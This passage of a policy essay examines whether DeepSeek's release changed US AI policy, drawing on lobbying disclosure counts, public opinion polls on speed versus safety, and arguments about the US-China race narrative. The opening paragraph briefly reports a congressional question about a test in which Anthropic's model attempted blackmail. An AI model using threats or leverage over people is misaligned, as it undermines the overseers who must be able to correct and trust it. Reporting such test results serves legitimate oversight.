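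Lawmakers sometimes discussed AI safety even when they described AI as a race. In June 2025 John Moolenaar opened a House hearing by declaring "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre, Newsday reported. But the discussion turned to whether people could control advanced AI, according to an account quoted in thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model had attempted blackmail. When Anthropic's Jack Clark tried to reassure him, Dunn answered, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better."

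### Lobbying since 2022

Lobbying is easier to measure because federal law requires lobbyists to report their work. For *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House lobbying disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence, data centres and autonomous vehicles, and counted everyone who reported lobbying on any of them. They work for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants more regulation of AI. The growth rates below are calculated from their totals.

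| Year | Lobbyists on all these subjects | Growth | Lobbyists on data centres | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | – | 68 | – |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 66% | 74 | 9% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 40% | 153 | 107% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 15% | 406 | 165% |

The large increase came in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. In 2025, the first year DeepSeek could have affected the total, it rose by 469, about half the previous year's increase. A count by the research group OpenSecrets also shows a turning point in 2023, when the number of organisations lobbying on AI tripled, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*.

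Lobbying on data centres sped up in 2025, and some of it cited competition with China. In November, a coalition that included Meta, Microsoft and Google said it wanted to strengthen national security "in the AI race against China". But companies were also dealing with grid connections, electricity prices and local opposition, and the number of data-centre lobbyists had already doubled in 2024. Lobbying disclosures show which issues people lobbied on but don't record the arguments they used.

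Headcounts are also a poor measure of spending. Nvidia increased its federal lobbying spending nearly eightfold in 2025, to almost $5 million, and OpenAI increased its by about 70%, to just under $3 million, according to Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Nvidia's increase came in the same year that officials restricted the H20 chip and then relented. DeepSeek may have contributed to the increase indirectly by making the chip controversial, but Nvidia used its influence to keep selling to China.

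The technology industry had plenty of access to the administration by the end of 2025. On 10 December, two days after Trump approved the H200 sales, technology executives met him and Howard Lutnick at the White House and pressed for more AI chip exports, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025).

### Public opinion on speed and safety

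Polls give little support to the idea that DeepSeek frightened Americans into wanting faster AI and politicians simply followed them. Issues & Insights (2025) polled 1,478 adults from 29 to 31 January 2025 and concluded that the news bothered Americans "quite a bit". But in the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted two weeks later for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 57% of registered voters said they had never heard of DeepSeek.

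Most Americans preferred caution both before and after the shock. In a June 2024 poll reported by Time, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be first. The AI Policy Institute, which favours slower development, sponsored that poll. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reported a spring 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted maximum speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters chose managing risks carefully over advancing rapidly "to stay ahead of countries like China".

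These questions differ too much to show a trend of a few points, but they are similar enough to rule out a large swing towards speed. Later polls also suggest there was no such swing. In February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reported that in April a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China.

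Gallup (2026) has asked the same question about AI every year. The share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Scepticism among young people therefore grew over the period that includes the DeepSeek shock, but no evidence links the two.

Opinion on exports is harder to compare. In December 2024, 62% of adults supported a ban on exporting AI products to hostile countries, according to Axios' *Americans see AI as competitive advantage* (2024). In February 2025, ARI found that 73% of registered voters wanted to restrict chip sales to China. The second question was specifically about chips, and the pollster first told people that China relied on American designs to build its AI. Either difference could explain the 11-point increase.

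In June 2024, the pollster America's New Majority Project asked people about rapid AI development, then asked again after raising the possibility that China might become the world leader. Support for fast development rose by 14 points, to 33%. The China argument therefore persuaded some voters half a year before V3, but two-thirds still did not support fast development.

In June 2026, 36% of American adults thought China was ahead in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Even so, only 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important. If anything, officials who used the race to argue against regulation were leading public opinion rather than responding to it.

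### The case that DeepSeek mattered

The best argument that DeepSeek influenced policy is that it changed what people believed about America's lead. Someone who thinks China is years behind can support a few months of safety testing with little risk to that lead. Before R1, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had put the lead at two to three years; afterwards he called DeepSeek a "turning point", The Diplomat reported. Sacks estimated the lead at three to six months. If it is that short, a few months of testing could use up all of it.

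Some people in Congress described a similar change. In her opening statement at the April 2025 hearing on DeepSeek, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said that members had already understood that American leadership was threatened, but that the threat was now "plain as day". The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) argues that by the middle of that year the race with China had become Congress's dominant concern about AI.

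DeepSeek's absence from later orders is only weak evidence that officials had forgotten the company. It could have changed their views without being cited. A speechwriter who mentioned DeepSeek in February might write "China" in November and mean much the same thing.

But a belief that the lead is short does not imply a particular policy. The law firm Mintz thought in January 2025 that DeepSeek called Trump's hands-off approach into question, because it strengthened the case of people in the White House who wanted tighter regulation of technology exports. Anthropic concluded from R1 that the government should test models more. The R Street article also describes a change over two years, most of which had passed before R1 came out.

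### The case that it only supplied an argument

The opposing account starts well before DeepSeek. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to a development plan that China published in 2017. That year, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an AI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that privacy rules on facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The Biden administration then made slowing China a goal with its October 2022 chip controls.

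On this view, companies and officials had the policies ready and used whatever Chinese success was in the news to justify them. The best evidence is that people cited the race with China for opposite purposes, so the race alone does not explain why officials chose one policy over another. Roll Call found Republicans citing it to support coal power and faster permits, while Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, cited it to oppose Trump's chip sales. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that people used the story "to unlock" policies that should stand on their own merits.

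*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who worked on the study behind the Transformer article, as writing that the idea of the United States and China racing to dominate AI began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. He argues that Chinese officials mostly do not describe AI in those terms and that the real race is between American companies. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy focuses on using AI across the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence.

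Officials act on what they believe, so DeepSeek could have changed American policy whether or not China is racing. Transformer also has a stake in the subject, since it discloses that its main funder supported some of the research groups that shaped Biden's chip controls. And an old argument may become more persuasive over time. The China argument did not stop the 2023 safety order, but companies used it more successfully under Trump. DeepSeek may be part of the reason, although a simpler explanation is that Trump already agreed with them.

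This second account fits the table better for building, safety rules and international talks, because the main decisions in those areas either predate the shock or have sufficient causes without it. It also helps explain the looser chip rules, which Phenomenal World (2025) attributed partly to American technology companies looking for customers abroad. It does not explain why Congress named a Hangzhou hedge fund in a defence law.

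The H20 requirement of April 2025 remains the hardest case to judge, because the large Chinese orders that are the main alternative explanation were partly a result of demand for DeepSeek's models. The Commerce Department's internal papers from late January to early April 2025 could show whether DeepSeek, the orders or the stated fear of a Chinese supercomputer prompted officials to act, and whether they had decided to do so before members of Congress wrote to the administration about DeepSeek.
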